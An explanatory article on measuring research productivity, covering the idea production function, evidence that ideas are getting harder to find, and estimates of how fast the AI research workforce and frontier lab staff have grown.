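# Growth of the AI research workforce and whether AI research is becoming less productive

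## What research productivity is and how it is calculated

Research productivity is the amount of technological progress that a given amount of research yields. Economists devised the measure to study growth in industries and whole economies, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, where research effort has multiplied. The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their total staff grew by a factor of two to three each year between 2023 and 2025, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI reported in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). AI systems also improved fast in those years, but it is unclear whether each unit of research effort yielded as much progress as before or whether the labs had to hire ever more people to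 keep the same pace.

Economists compare progress with effort in two ways. On the same data, one measure can show a steep decline while the other shows a healthy return. Much of the disagreement over whether AI research is becoming less productive comes from confusing the two.

### Effort, progress and growth rates

Research effort means the total input to research in a period. In the narrowest definition, it is the number of researchers. Wider definitions add compute, the amount of computation a lab uses. In particular, they add experimental compute, which is used to test ideas rather than to do the final training of a released model or serve users. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI systems that do research, and experimental compute into a single quantity.

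Progress is harder to measure because ideas have no natural unit. Economists instead track the level of a technology and treat its rise as the output of research. For AI, the usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of performance. If training a model to a certain level of performance took 900 units of compute last year and takes 300 this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

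Growth rates in this literature are nearly always given as the change in the natural logarithm of a quantity over a year. A quantity that doubles each year grows at ln 2, or 0.69, and one that triples grows at ln 3, or 1.10. These rates can be added across years. Tripling for two years multiplies a quantity by nine, and 1.10 plus 1.10 is ln 9, whereas two annual increases of 200 per cent do not add up to the total increase of 800 per cent. Readers who do not know the convention will misread published figures. For example, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a doubling every two years as growth of 35 per cent a year, which is ln 2 divided by two. Ordinary compounding would give 41 per cent.

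An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If the output equals the input raised to some power, the elasticity is that power.

### The idea production function

Both measures rest on an equation from the economist Charles Jones. Earlier models of growth, Paul Romer's of 1990 among them, implied that technology grows faster in proportion to the number of researchers. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. In the notation now common in work on AI, its idea production function is

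dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the amount by which it improves per unit of time, S is research effort, and θ is a constant for how easy the field is in general. Dividing both sides by A turns the absolute improvement into a growth rate, g_A:

g_A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress increases when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the researchers make twice the progress. If λ is 3/4, they make only 1.68 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Nobody has settled the value of λ. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 as their benchmark, partly because they already adjust effort for talent in another way, and partly because a different λ would change the size of a trend in research productivity but not its direction. They also note that λ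 may depend on how quickly research expands, since a field that tries to double its research within one year will waste more of it than a field that doubles gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 3/4 instead, but acknowledges that λ is hard to separate from the other exponent.

The other exponent, β (beta), determines how past discoveries affect new ones. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) describes two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more effective, which is called the "standing on shoulders" effect. They can also use up the easy finds, just as each catch from a pond of 100 fish makes the next one harder. The exponent on A, 1−β, is the net result of these two effects.

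A positive β means that *proportional* progress gets harder as technology advances, but the absolute improvements each researcher makes shrink only if β exceeds 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and the technology level has quadrupled. Each researcher now makes absolute improvements twice as large as before, but the base is four times as large, so the growth rate per researcher has halved.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper by Bloom and colleagues, questions whether progress should be measured in proportional terms. Bloom and colleagues themselves allow that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The convention is easy to defend for algorithmic efficiency, since a tripling cuts the compute needed for a given result by two thirds, whatever the starting level. It can fail for other measures. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024),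 in *Estimating Idea Production*, advise choosing a scale for A on which exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in A, a condition that a test score with a ceiling of 100 points cannot meet.

### Why r is the ratio of two growth rates

Few people know λ and β for any field, but under steady progress their ratio follows from two numbers that are much easier to get. Erdil and colleagues give a short derivation.

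Steady progress means that A grows at a constant rate. The left side of the second equation above is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, even though S and A are both rising. Taking logarithms gives

ln g_A = ln θ + λ ln S − β ln A

Now consider how each term changes over time. The left side does not change, and neither does ln θ. The logarithm of S changes at the growth rate of effort, g_S, and the logarithm of A changes at g_A. That leaves

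0 = λ g_S − β g_A

and after rearranging,

r = λ/β = g_A/g_S

This ratio is the return to research. On a steady path, every doubling of effort accompanies r doublings of the technology level. Because r does not depend on the constant θ, it can be compared between fields that differ greatly in how easy they are. The two growth rates do not determine λ and β separately. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.63 gives about the same r as a λ of 0.75 with a β of 0.47. An analyst who assumes more duplication, and so a lower λ, must therefore accept a lower β, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does when it sets λ to 3/4.

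### A worked example

Take an invented field that starts with 100 researchers. Their number doubles every year, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The return to research is

r = ln 3 / ln 2 = 1.10 / 0.69 ≈ 1.6

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by the *amount* of research effort, whereas r divides it by the *growth rate* of effort. In the first year, their measure is 1.10 divided by 100 researchers, or 0.0110. A year later, efficiency is still tripling but with 200 researchers, so research productivity has halved to 0.0055.

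| Year | Researchers | Algorithmic efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Research productivity | Return to research (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.0110 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 200 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.0055 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 400 | 9 | 1.10 | 0.0027 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 800 | 27 | 1.10 | 0.0014 | 1.6 |

Research productivity halves every year while r stays constant. The field therefore needs eight times the staff it had three years ago to keep up the same pace, even though efficiency is growing faster than the number of staff.

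The halving comes entirely from growth in the number of researchers. When progress is steady, the numerator of research productivity is constant, so the ratio must fall exactly as fast as effort rises. Suppose the number of researchers in a second field also doubles every year, but the technology improves by only 10 per cent. Its r is only 0.14, yet its research productivity also halves every year. In a third field, effort grows by 2 per cent a year and the technology by 1 per cent. Research productivity there falls by only 2 per cent a year, which looks healthy, though its r of 0.5 is less than a third of the first field's. Bloom and colleagues found a real case of this in computer chips, where research productivity fell quickly although β was far lower than in the economy as a whole.

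### What each measure is good for

Bloom and colleagues chose their definition to test an assumption in many growth models, that a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. If that were true, research productivity would stay level however many researchers a field employed, and a subsidy that permanently enlarged the research workforce would permanently raise the growth rate. A sustained fall in research productivity refutes the assumption. It means that the field must keep adding researchers to maintain its growth rate, and the rate of the fall shows how quickly it must add them.

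The return to research is the figure to use when asking how a change in effort would affect progress. If effort grew half as fast from now on, progress on a steady path would eventually settle at half its former rate. If hiring stopped, progress would continue but slow. In the invented field, with λ at 1 and the staff frozen at 100, efficiency would rise 2.3-fold instead of threefold in the first year after the freeze, 1.7-fold in the second, and about 16 per cent in the tenth.

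The return, r, also matters to the debate on whether AI could speed up its own development. If AI systems do the research, progress adds to research effort, and a higher r strengthens this feedback. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such feedback could overcome diminishing returns. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress could accelerate without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs only if the product of three factors exceeds 1: r, the elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities, and the elasticity of those capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. A fall in research productivity in Bloom's sense does not settle whether such acceleration is possible, because it occurs at any positive r when a field progresses steadily and research effort grows.

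Simple division also assumes steady progress, so it can mislead when growth rates change. Suppose a field has a true r of 1.5, with effort growing at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year and the technology at 0.15. New investment then causes effort to double every year. The technology is still growing at 0.15 at first, so an analyst who divides the current rates gets about 0.2 and wrongly concludes that returns have collapsed. Progress has not yet caught up with the increase in effort. It takes nearly six years to reach nine tenths of its new steady rate if λ is 1, and four times as long if λ is 1/4. Erdil and colleagues therefore consider the method fit for rough estimates, but warn that it can mislead when λ is small. One would expect the problem to be worst in a young field that suddenly receives a lot of money.

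### The order of the calculation

To calculate r for AI, an analyst first decides whose effort to count. Erdil and colleagues give the example of chess programs, where one could count the people who work on the leading chess engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrow count often grows far faster because it starts from a lower base, and faster growth in measured effort means a lower r for the same progress.

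To measure progress, researchers have to estimate algorithmic efficiency, which they cannot observe directly. They either choose a benchmark and a passing score and track how much compute it takes to reach that score, or they fit a statistical model of performance and derive a single average figure from it. Erdil and colleagues find neither approach fully satisfactory, because an improvement may save a lot of compute in large models and little in small ones.

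Dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of the number of researchers gives a first estimate of r, which then needs correcting for other inputs, most obviously compute. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of the inputs, weighting each by its share of research spending. Suppose that half the budget in the invented field goes on experimental compute, which triples every year. Effort then grows at 0.90 instead of 0.69, and r drops from 1.6 to 1.2 with no change in the progress made.

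If a rapidly growing field takes on weaker recruits, counting researchers exaggerates the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues deal with this by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers, so that a less talented researcher on lower pay counts as less than one researcher.

The newest correction is to include AI labour, since the work AI systems do in the labs is also research effort. If this work is growing faster than other research effort, leaving it out makes r too high. Cunningham and colleagues list no available data on how much of the labs' research spending goes on running AI systems as researchers, so the size of the correction is unknown.

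## How the claim that ideas are getting harder to find was tested outside AI

Bloom and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether research becomes less productive over time. They released it as a working paper in 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. For each of several very different fields, they found a measure of technological progress going back decades, measured the research effort behind that progress, and calculated research productivity from the two.

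### How they measured effort

Bloom and colleagues divided research and development (R&D) spending by graduate wages instead of counting researchers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which they call the effective number of researchers.

In his review of the evidence for the OECD volume *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, the economist Matt Clancy gives the example, in round figures, of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Spending quadruples, but dividing it by the salary gives an effective number of 1,000 researchers in both years. If only half the budget goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists, and the other 500 effective researchers represent spending on equipment and materials.

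The wage series is the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, pay for a graduate of constant ability rose faster than the series shows, and the calculation exaggerates the growth of effort. Bloom and colleagues got similar results when they used GDP per person instead of wages.

### From the whole economy to single technologies

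For the US economy as a whole, the measure of progress is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Research effort is investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books and films. Research productivity is growth divided by effort. Since the 1930s, effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23 in that fall, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two. At this rate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same pace.

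Economists who defend constant research productivity explain these aggregate figures by growth in the number of products. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on ten products, and later 2,000 work on twenty. Each product still has 100 researchers and may improve as fast as before, but the national total shows twice the effort for the same growth rate. Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies to check whether this was happening.

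The main case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The paper adds up the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and finds that research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. It assumes a constant growth rate for chip density instead of estimating it year by year. If progress has slowed, research productivity has fallen even further than the paper estimates.

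Crops are easier to compare over long periods, because an ear of corn is much the same product today as it was fifty years ago. Yields per acre of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on breeding and engineering better corn rose 23-fold. With research on pesticides and other crop protection included, the increase was only about fivefold. Research productivity for corn fell by a factor of 52 on the narrower definition and 12 on the broader one.

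In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in absolute amounts, because life expectancy rises by a fairly steady number of years per decade rather than exponentially. One measure is the number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Drug research effort rose ninefold from 1970, while approvals showed little trend. Approvals per unit of effort had fallen to one-eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to one-fifth of that level by 2014.

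The study also measured years of life saved from particular diseases, counting publications or clinical trials as the research effort. In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But the ratio had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so research on a problem can become easier for a decade before it gets harder.

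Three technologies and one branch of medicine could all be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also examined thousands of publicly traded US companies. They used growth in sales, market value, employment and revenue per worker as rough signs of innovation. Averaged over all their samples, research productivity fell about 9 per cent a year, so a firm needed 15 times as many researchers as thirty years earlier to achieve the same growth. They kept only decades in which a firm grew, which could bias the result. When they included the other firms and treated any growth below 1 per cent as 1 per cent, the fall over three decades shrank only from a factor of 9.2 to 7.9.

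Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the company-level test on China and Germany and found declines there too. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, notes that the German decline was similar to the American one and the Chinese decline was much steeper. He also reports that Miyagawa and Ishikawa, who studied five rich countries, found falling research productivity in manufacturing in all five but mixed results in information services. In Germany, research productivity in those services was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before.

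### How steeply returns diminish

Bloom and colleagues estimated β, a measure of how steeply returns diminish, to separate the difficulty of the research from the growth of the field. They divided the rate at which research productivity fell by the rate at which the technology grew. For chips, that is roughly 7 per cent divided by 35 per cent, or 0.2, and for the whole economy it is about 5 per cent divided by 1.5 per cent, or more than 3.

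The table uses Bloom and colleagues' 2017 figures. Its last column is 1/β, which equals the return to research, r, if progress is steady and λ is 1.

| Case | Rise in effort | Research productivity, change per year | β | 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Firms by sales, three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Firms by employment, three decades | 4.0-fold | −14.5% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
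| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Corn, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| Cotton, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 | – |

These estimates differ by a factor of more than thirty between chips and corn. Each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of chip density in semiconductors, but only about a one-tenth increase in yield for corn seed. Chip companies kept expanding their research because demand for better chips grew so fast, which Bloom and colleagues attribute to the usefulness of computing in almost every industry. Because the estimates vary so much, the finding that research productivity falls nearly everywhere is little help in guessing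 r for an unmeasured field such as AI, which could resemble chips or corn.

### Why research might get harder

Measuring the decline in the ratio of progress to effort does not explain it. The simplest explanation is that researchers use up the easy ideas first. Economists tend to infer this from the decline itself, because nobody can observe the stock of undiscovered ideas. It also cannot be the full explanation, because the productivity of cancer research rose early on.

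Duplicated research might also explain the measured decline in productivity. To allow for it, Bloom and colleagues consider halving the growth rate of research effort, an adjustment they regard as extreme. For chips, this would reduce the fall in research productivity from 18-fold to about fourfold, so duplication could account for much of the measured decline but not all of it.

Benjamin Jones (2009), a different economist from Charles Jones, argued that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything, which he called the burden of knowledge. He found that inventors were getting older at their first patent and that research teams had grown. Van Reenen, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, told Relihan in *New ideas are getting harder to find* that people therefore spend longer in education and specialise narrowly to make the learning manageable. They then need large teams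 to combine their specialisms, which is itself complicated.

Longer training alone cannot explain declines as large as Bloom and colleagues found. If researchers retire at 65 and start independent work at 30 instead of 25, they lose only an eighth of their working years. If the burden of knowledge explains these declines, most of its effect would have to come from specialisation and the drawbacks of teamwork. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, add that when disciplines fragment, researchers find it harder to combine ideas from different fields. They suggest that AI could make existing knowledge easier to search and let smaller teams do work that used to need large ones.

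Which of these explanations is right affects what AI systems could do for research. An AI system that has absorbed the literature of many fields does not need ten years of study or a collaborator from another field, so it could escape much of the burden of knowledge. It would not have this advantage if the easy ideas have run out.

Some explanations for the decline in research productivity are institutional. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have turned to "defensive" R&D, which protects their market position without advancing the technology. Clancy's OECD review lists companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the pressure on scientists to collect citations. If these are the main causes, better institutions could reverse part of the decline.

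### Percentages or absolute gains

In his OECD review, Clancy treats the choice of a proportional measure as central to the dispute. He illustrates this with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. Since yields started near 100 bushels and ended near 150, their growth rate fell from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. Bloom and colleagues would count this decline as ideas getting harder to find. Their critics reply that the same research effort produced the same extra corn each year, so ideas did not get harder to find.

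*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, an essay on a progress studies forum, makes the objection by comparing research to fuel. If a vehicle gains the same amount of speed every second, its speed grows by a smaller percentage each second, even though each unit of fuel does as much as before. Applying the method of Bloom and colleagues to fuel and speed can give a β of around 3, though no ideas are involved.

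Clancy's reply, in his essay, is that growth models already allow for steady absolute gains. They assume that a fixed quantity of real research resources produces a fixed absolute amount of progress. But those resources include computers, instruments and libraries, which improve as the economy grows. If A is the level of technology, R is real research spending and α is a constant, then

dA/dt = α × R

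Now let R equal the wage, w, times the effective number of researchers, S. Dividing by A gives

g_A = α × (w/A) × S

In these models, wages rise roughly in line with technology, so w/A is constant and a constant S produces constant exponential growth. A thousand researchers with ever better equipment should therefore sustain the same percentage growth rate, but Bloom and colleagues found that they do not. The reply depends on research equipment improving about as fast as the rest of the economy.

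The objection can also be tested more directly, because absolute gains per researcher shrink only if β exceeds 1. The estimates for the whole economy and for corn are far above 1, so the decline there does not depend on the choice of scale. The same is true of the medical cases, which used absolute measures from the start. Chip density, however, doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, which makes each year's absolute gain roughly three million times larger at the end than at the start, for 18 times the effort. On an absolute scale, chip research became vastly *more* productive. The objection is therefore strongest for the fields that progressed fastest, including AI.

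Another objection is that the output measure leaves out some of the goals researchers pursue, such as lower energy use in chips and drought resistance in crops. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it can explain enough of the measured decline in research productivity. For corn research to be as productive as ever, the share of it aimed at yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95 per cent. For chip research, the share aimed at density would have to have fallen from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent.

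Other critics say progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, not from refining old ones. For example, breeding faster horses may have become hopeless, but people built cars. The medical, company and economy-wide figures partly address this objection, because they include gains from new types of drugs and products as well as from improvements to old ones. These broader measures are also noisier, since total factor productivity changes for reasons unrelated to technology, such as a shift in consumer spending towards services.

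### Inventions that markets do not turn into growth

An article in the magazine Asterisk argues that researchers still produce good ideas at the old rate but markets have become worse at using them. For example, if breeders develop better seeds but farmers do not buy them, yields stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues' method would count that as a failure of research.

The evidence comes mainly from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years, looking first at how R&D led to patents and then at how patents led to growth. They found no general decline in patents per unit of R&D, which rose on average. They also found that firms whose patenting grew faster raised their labour productivity faster, and that this link stayed fairly steady. But the average firm's growth, after allowing for its patents,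 declined.

To check whether the newer patents were trivial, Fort and colleagues looked separately at breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to Asterisk, which relied on the paper's 2025 version, firms produced three times as many of these per dollar of R&D as in 1977. Yet the stock market value of the average patent fell. Asterisk connects this with work by Decker and colleagues, who found that individual firms' productivity kept growing as before, while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones.

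Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a related conclusion without relying on patent counts. In US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, the effect of R&D on a firm's productivity rose sharply. They infer that innovations also became obsolete faster as rivals overtook them, so each firm's research could have become more effective while the economy as a whole gained little.

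This evidence weakens the claim that inventors have run out of ideas, but it has limits. A patent is a legal document, and firms can file more of them for strategic reasons. Bloom and colleagues cite earlier research that raised concerns about *falling* patents per research dollar. Market failures also cannot explain chips, where density kept doubling on schedule but the effort required rose 18-fold. Nor do they easily explain drug approvals, which come before a drug has sold anything. If research productivity had stayed constant across the whole economy, the growth rate would have risen 23-fold. Market failures would have had to cancel almost all of that rise, yet the slowdown they are supposed to explain is less than twofold.

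The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) points out that the dispute matters for hopes of using AI as a large research workforce. If the main constraint is lower gains per researcher, more researchers are the remedy, but if the obstacle is in the market, a much larger supply of inventions may do little for growth. The market argument has less force for progress *within* AI, because a lab can measure how much compute a training method saves before anyone buys the model.

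### Disruptive papers and crowded fields

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a measure called the CD index. The index measures whether later work that cites a paper also cites that paper's sources. For example, if six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only its sources, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that the paper has replaced its predecessors, and −1 means that it has reinforced them. Average scores fell steeply over the decades in every broad field.

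Much of that fall may come from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing its sources, and it scores 1, the maximum. Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, showed that such records were more common among older papers and that most of the original documents did contain references. They attributed the reported decline to this error, because false perfect scores became rarer as records improved, which lowered the average. Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains after excluding these records. Until the two sides agree on the size of the decline, it is weak support for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

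Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers to study the size of fields rather than the passage of time. In fields that publish more papers each year, citations concentrate more on papers that are already famous, and the list of the most-cited works changes more slowly. They argue that readers who cannot keep up with all the new papers rely on works everyone knows, so it is hard for a new idea to get attention.

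If they are right, rapid growth in the number of papers can slow a field even when plenty of good ideas remain. In the idea production function, this would lower λ, the exponent on effort, and leave β unchanged. But citations measure attention, and a field can make steady technical progress while its researchers keep citing the same classic papers. Engineers can adopt a better training method long before the paper describing it becomes one of the most cited.

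### Choices that a test on AI must make

Which research is counted can change the result more than any refinement of the statistics. When Bloom and colleagues recalculated the Moore's law case with each firm's R&D weighted by the share of its patents in semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of 8 instead of 18. When they counted only Intel's R&D, it fell by a factor of 347. Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth greatly exaggerates the growth of the effort behind better chips. For the same progress in density, the patent-weighted count implies a β of about 0.14 and the Intel count about 0.39. An analyst who counts only the staff of today's leading AI labs, several of which were tiny or did not exist a decade ago, risks exaggerating the growth of research effort in the same way.

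Estimating an AI lab's research effort by dividing its budget by the average graduate wage would count a jump in the pay of scarce AI specialists as extra effort. It would also count spending on chips as if it paid for researchers, although computation gets cheaper over time and salaries do not. Dividing by the specialists' own pay fixes only the first problem, so in AI it is better to measure compute separately.

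A technical measure of output, such as algorithmic efficiency, avoids most of the market problem but covers only part of what researchers try to achieve. If a lab moves half its staff from making training cheaper to improving safety or coding ability, a test based only on training efficiency will show a fall in productivity that did not happen.

The length of the record also affects the conclusion. Someone who studied cancer research in 1985, with ten years of data, would have concluded that ideas were getting easier to find. The current boom in AI research has not lasted much longer than ten years.

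## Counting AI researchers and engineers

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so the total depends on whom an analyst counts. The narrowest definition covers only research staff at the frontier labs. A wider one includes everyone who publishes AI papers, wherever they work. Some analysts count everyone whose job is to build AI systems, and the broadest totals include anyone with AI skills.

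The count should cover the people whose work contributes to the progress being measured. If the measure is the algorithmic efficiency of the best models, that means the labs' own researchers and the academics whose published methods the labs adopt, but not an engineer who adapts a finished model for a bank's call centre. Counting only the labs' researchers could exaggerate the growth of effort, as in the Intel case, while counting every AI engineer would include many people who do no research.

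### People who build AI systems

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, published a new count of American AI workers in June 2026. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Sonali Subbu Rathinam and Ronnie Kinoshita argue that earlier totals were too high. Most earlier analysts counted either whole occupations, such as software developers, or everyone with certain skills. Both methods mix people who build AI systems with people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose work AI may change. For instance, a count based on skills could include a marketing manager whose job advert asks for experience with chatbots but who has never trained a model.

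CSET counts a job as AI development only if it requires specialised knowledge and contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems. This covers people who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy these systems. CSET built a machine learning classifier to identify such jobs and ran it on US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026. It then used a separate dataset of employee profiles to estimate how many people hold these jobs.

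The United States had an estimated 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, about 0.3 per cent of total employment of around 160 million. The jobs cluster in highly technical occupations, but the proportion of AI developers varies widely among them, so counting workers by job title could not have produced the same figure.

The classifier also identified about 1.6 million AI development postings since 2010, including 331,445 in 2025, roughly four times the yearly average for the rest of the period. Demand has clearly surged, but the workforce may not have grown at the same rate, because employers advertise some jobs repeatedly and never fill others. The figure of 519,000 covers a single month, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

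Any method of counting a rare kind of worker is also sensitive to small errors. Wrongly including one in every thousand of the country's other workers would add about 160,000 people, nearly a third of CSET's total. Such an error matters less for growth rates if it stays constant over time.

CSET's count includes people who deploy AI systems, which is the larger problem for studying research productivity. Including them suits CSET's purpose of planning training and education, but a company that puts an existing model into its products needs many engineers and may produce no new methods. OpenAI and Anthropic together employ fewer than 2 per cent as many people as CSET counts, including all their sales and office staff. Hiring at ordinary companies could therefore change the national total far more than hiring at the two labs.

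The broadest definition, everyone with AI skills, has the same problem to a greater degree. The usual sources are job adverts and the skills people list on professional profiles. CSET's figure is substantially smaller than the earlier, broader counts, which suggests that those counts included many people who do not develop AI. Growth is also hard to interpret, because when "AI skills" becomes a fashionable phrase, more people add it to their profiles and the total rises even if nobody has changed jobs.

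### Published authors

Counting people who have written AI papers measures research effort better, since each of them has contributed to at least one piece of research. Analysts take their names from bibliographic databases or the programmes of major machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS. These records cover universities and companies in most countries and go back decades, so studies of where researchers train and work often rely on them.

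There is no agreed total number of AI researchers, because counts based on publications depend on which venues are classed as AI, how many years an author is counted after a paper, and how well the database separates people with the same name. A student who writes one paper and then leaves research counts as much as someone who publishes every month.

Changes in how people share credit can also distort the growth rate. Suppose a field publishes 10,000 papers a year with three authors each, and a decade later publishes 10,000 a year with six authors each. The number of names on papers has doubled, but if each person now appears on twice as many papers, the field has as many researchers as before. Detecting this requires counting distinct people, which depends on matching names correctly.

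The most serious gap in author counts is at the frontier labs. When a company stops publishing its training methods, its researchers drop out of the count even though they are still doing research. If labs become more secretive as they grow, author counts will understate the growth of research effort where it is fastest, and research will look more productive than it is.

### Staff at the frontier labs

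Company headcounts avoid the problem of secrecy because they include people who never publish, but they also include employees who don't do research. The main public collection of headcounts is Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database that draws on company disclosures, statements by executives and press reports. Epoch AI looks for figures on full-time, permanent staff, excluding workers such as part-time contractors who label data. The database has 51 staff records, spread unevenly across companies and years.

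A better source for Anthropic is the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, before its planned stock market listing. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), Anthropic reported there that it had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, and that headcount grew by about 170 per cent in the year to 30 September 2026. This implies roughly 1,960 employees in September 2025.

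The Information, a technology news site, reported that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 and OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

The last column of the table gives the average factor by which the staff multiplied per year since the row above.

| Company and date | Staff | Annual growth factor |
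|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, start of 2023 | 85 | – |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | 940 | 3.3 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 (implied) | 1,960 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5,300 | 2.7 |
| OpenAI, 2016 | 52 | – |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | 375 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI, late 2023 | 770 | about 2.5 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 4,500 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI, end of 2026 (planned) | 8,000 | 2.1 |

Anthropic's staff grew from 940 to 5,300 in the 21 months after the end of 2024, a factor of 5.64. The logarithmic growth rate was ln(5.64)/1.75 = 0.99 a year, which means the staff multiplied by about 2.7 each year.

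Anthropic's revenue figures are consistent with its headcount figures. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million over the last twelve months, up from $1.4 million a year earlier, a factor of 4.7. Revenue rose by about 1,200 per cent, a factor of 13, which implies that the number of employees grew about 2.8-fold. This is close enough to the 2.7-fold headcount growth given the rounding. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue over those twelve months at $35 billion, and dividing that by 5,300 employees also gives $6.6 million. All these numbers come from Anthropic, so their consistency does not independently confirm them.

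The OpenAI series has weaker support. The Financial Times based its report on two people with knowledge of the plans, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*. The 2016 figure comes from a tax form on which OpenAI's non-profit listed everyone it employed during the calendar year, so it may have had fewer employees at any one time.

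Dates also cause errors, because a published staff count may be months old, as Epoch AI warns. If OpenAI already had 4,500 employees at the start of 2026, its growth factor since late 2023 would be about 2.3 instead of 2.1, and its planned growth factor for 2026 would be 1.8. Such errors matter most over short intervals, but a few months would hardly change the result for 2016 to early 2023.

Some firms also sell estimates of company staff, compiled from professional networking profiles, surveys and other sources. Estimates based mostly on such data put Anthropic at about 2,300 people in autumn 2025, some 17 per cent more than its own filing implies. Similar data put OpenAI at about 7,400, far above the 4,500 reported half a year later. An analyst who compared an early press figure with a recent one from a commercial database would overstate growth.

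### Google, Meta and the Chinese labs

Google DeepMind had roughly 6,700 staff in autumn 2025 and was growing by about 40 per cent a year, though this estimate rests on a few press reports and commercial estimates. It is consistent with Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), in which OpenAI and Anthropic still had far fewer staff than Google DeepMind.

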